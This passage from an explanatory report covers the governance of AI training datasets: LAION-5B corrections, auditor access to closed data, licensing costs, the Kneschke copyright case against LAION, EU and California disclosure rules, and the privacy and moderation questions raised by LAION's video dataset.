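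Builders can correct a dataset after release by publishing a new version with entries removed. Someone with an old copy of LAION-5B can compare its table with Re-LAION's and delete every row missing from the new one, without downloading all the images again. The removed entries stay in any copy whose holder doesn't do this. Removals have to come in large batches so that comparing versions doesn't reveal which links were harmful. Re-LAION's research edition removed about 29,000 other pairs for every link that matched a list of suspected abuse images. A person who asks LAION to remove a private photograph may have to wait for the next large update.

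Companies could let auditors examine closed data without making it public. In 2024, during a lawsuit over text, OpenAI let experts for The New York Times search its training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. The newspaper's lawyers said that these experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the results. OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper's side had requested. Such inspection is slow, and the company controls the equipment. Access also took a lawsuit, which most auditors of stereotypes or privacy could not count on.

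It would be cheaper for companies to run auditors' programs on their data and publish the totals. For example, Birhane and colleagues' hate-speech classifier could score a random sample of captions from a private dataset, giving auditors a figure to compare with LAION's. But auditors could not check that figure by reading the captions, and such checks are essential for rare content like hate speech.

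**Licensed data** costs money. Reuters reported in 2024 that the photo-hosting company Photobucket had discussed prices of 5 cents to $1 per picture with AI companies. At those prices, 5.85 billion pictures, the number in LAION-5B, would cost between about $290 million and $5.85 billion. Large companies could pay this but LAION could not, so a strict licensing requirement would further concentrate AI development in large companies, which LAION already complains about. Developers may not need that many pictures. In 2023 the CommonCanvas project trained image generators on about 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them, and used a model to write the captions. People rated its best generator about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on far more data.

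A photographer's licence also does not mean the people in the picture have consented. Sony AI did get consent from the people pictured in FHIBE, a dataset released in 2025 for testing models for bias. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, who were paid and can withdraw. LAION-5B has more than half a million times as many images. This kind of consent is practical for test datasets, but no one has shown how to obtain it for a web-scale training set.

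### Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION

Copyright law may settle some of these questions before the AI field does. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building LAION-5B. *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), from CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, includes the Federal Court of Justice's summary of the facts. In the second half of 2021, LAION's program downloaded a preview of the picture from a stock photo agency's website to check whether the picture matched its description. The agency's site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

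LAION relies on two exceptions in German copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information. Section 44b lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose. Copyright owners can opt out, but for online works they must do so in machine-readable form. Section 60d applies only to research, and owners cannot opt out of it.

The regional court in Hamburg dismissed the lawsuit in September 2024 under the research exception. The appeal court upheld the dismissal in December 2025 and applied both exceptions, according to Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). It accepted that Kneschke could rely on the agency's prohibition, which was written as an ordinary sentence, but found he had not shown that machines could read it as an opt-out in 2021. Language models now handle such sentences easily, so a court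 might decide differently about a download made today.

The appeal court treated building the dataset as research because it was a methodical step towards later knowledge. Companies could also use the result, but the court held that this did not matter because no company had a decisive influence over LAION. If this reasoning stands, a non-profit may copy pictures whose owners have opted out and publish a table of links to them. Companies would not gain the same right. The table contains no images, so a company has to download its own copies and needs its own legal basis for doing so.

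The Federal Court heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the court has to decide whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining requires large quantities of data, so comparing one picture with one caption does not qualify. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The wording of the German law favours LAION, because it defines data mining as the analysis of "one or more" works.

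The law implements a European directive, so the judges may have to refer open questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported that they were poised to do so. The Federal Court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral would delay the final judgment, probably by more than a year.

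A Hungarian publisher's case against Google over generative AI is already before the EU's court. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court that the general data mining exception usually covers training AI models, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Developers would still need lawful access to the works, which rules out obvious piracy sites. The opinion is not binding, although the court often follows such advice. Szpunar also considered the questions about training inadmissible, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The court may therefore not answer those questions.

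A victory for Kneschke could prevent dataset builders from filtering pictures, because software must copy a picture before it can compare it with a hash list, detect a face in it or score it for nudity. A builder barred from downloading pictures could still publish the unfiltered links and captions, and the resulting dataset would be worse than LAION-5B by almost every measure. Auditors in Europe also need these copyright exceptions, because they make copies when they download samples.

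### Rules on disclosing training data

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models already on the market at that date. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, and give information about licensed data, users' data and synthetic data. California has required a high-level description of training datasets since January 2026.

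These summaries should make it harder to use LAION data without disclosing it, but they would not let anyone repeat the audits. A list of domains might show that a model was trained on data from a site that mostly hosts pornography, but not which captions mention Latina women or how many pictures contain a passport. The rules also apply to developers but not to organisations that only publish datasets.

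### LAION's video dataset

LAION released its largest dataset so far, LAION-BVD (Big Video Dataset), in August 2026. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) describe extracting 1.3 billion links to videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion from Common Crawl. They tried to download 130 million of these videos and obtained 80 million, which would take about 1,500 years to watch. They then cut some of the videos into clips and still frames and had AI models write the captions.

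LAION justifies the release much as it justified releasing LAION-5B, arguing that a few companies, mostly American, hold nearly all the large video datasets. This time its terms prohibit commercial use. LAION's *Dataset Versions* describes how the kind of access depends on the material.

| Part | Contents | Includes media files | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVD-URLs | 1.3 billion links | No | Hugging Face |
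| BVD-V-55M | 55 million video clips | Yes | Hugging Face |
| BVD-I-300M | 300 million still frames | Yes | Hugging Face |
| BVD-A-10M | 10 million audio clips | Yes | Hugging Face |
| BVD-RAW | 80 million whole videos | Yes | On request, for research institutions |

Access to a smaller audio collection is more tightly restricted. Hugging Face staff or the dataset's owners review each request by hand, which may take a few days, and applicants must confirm that their research is non-commercial, according to Hugging Face's *BVD-A-1.7M*.

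The checks on content are weaker than the rules on access. Hochlehnert and colleagues applied no additional safety filters to the videos they collected, because the three platforms already moderate what people upload. Moderation should make pornography much rarer than it was in LAION-5B. But Thiel had found many abuse images on mainstream social media, and since 2024 LAION has advised checking scraped data against hash lists as well.

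Privacy could be a bigger problem in the video dataset than in the image datasets. The largest category of videos, at 22%, is "People & Blogs", where people often film themselves, their families and their homes. LAION usually advises people to have a picture removed from the original website, but that does not work here because LAION now publishes the clips and frames themselves. Someone who deletes a video from YouTube will still appear in any copies LAION has already released.
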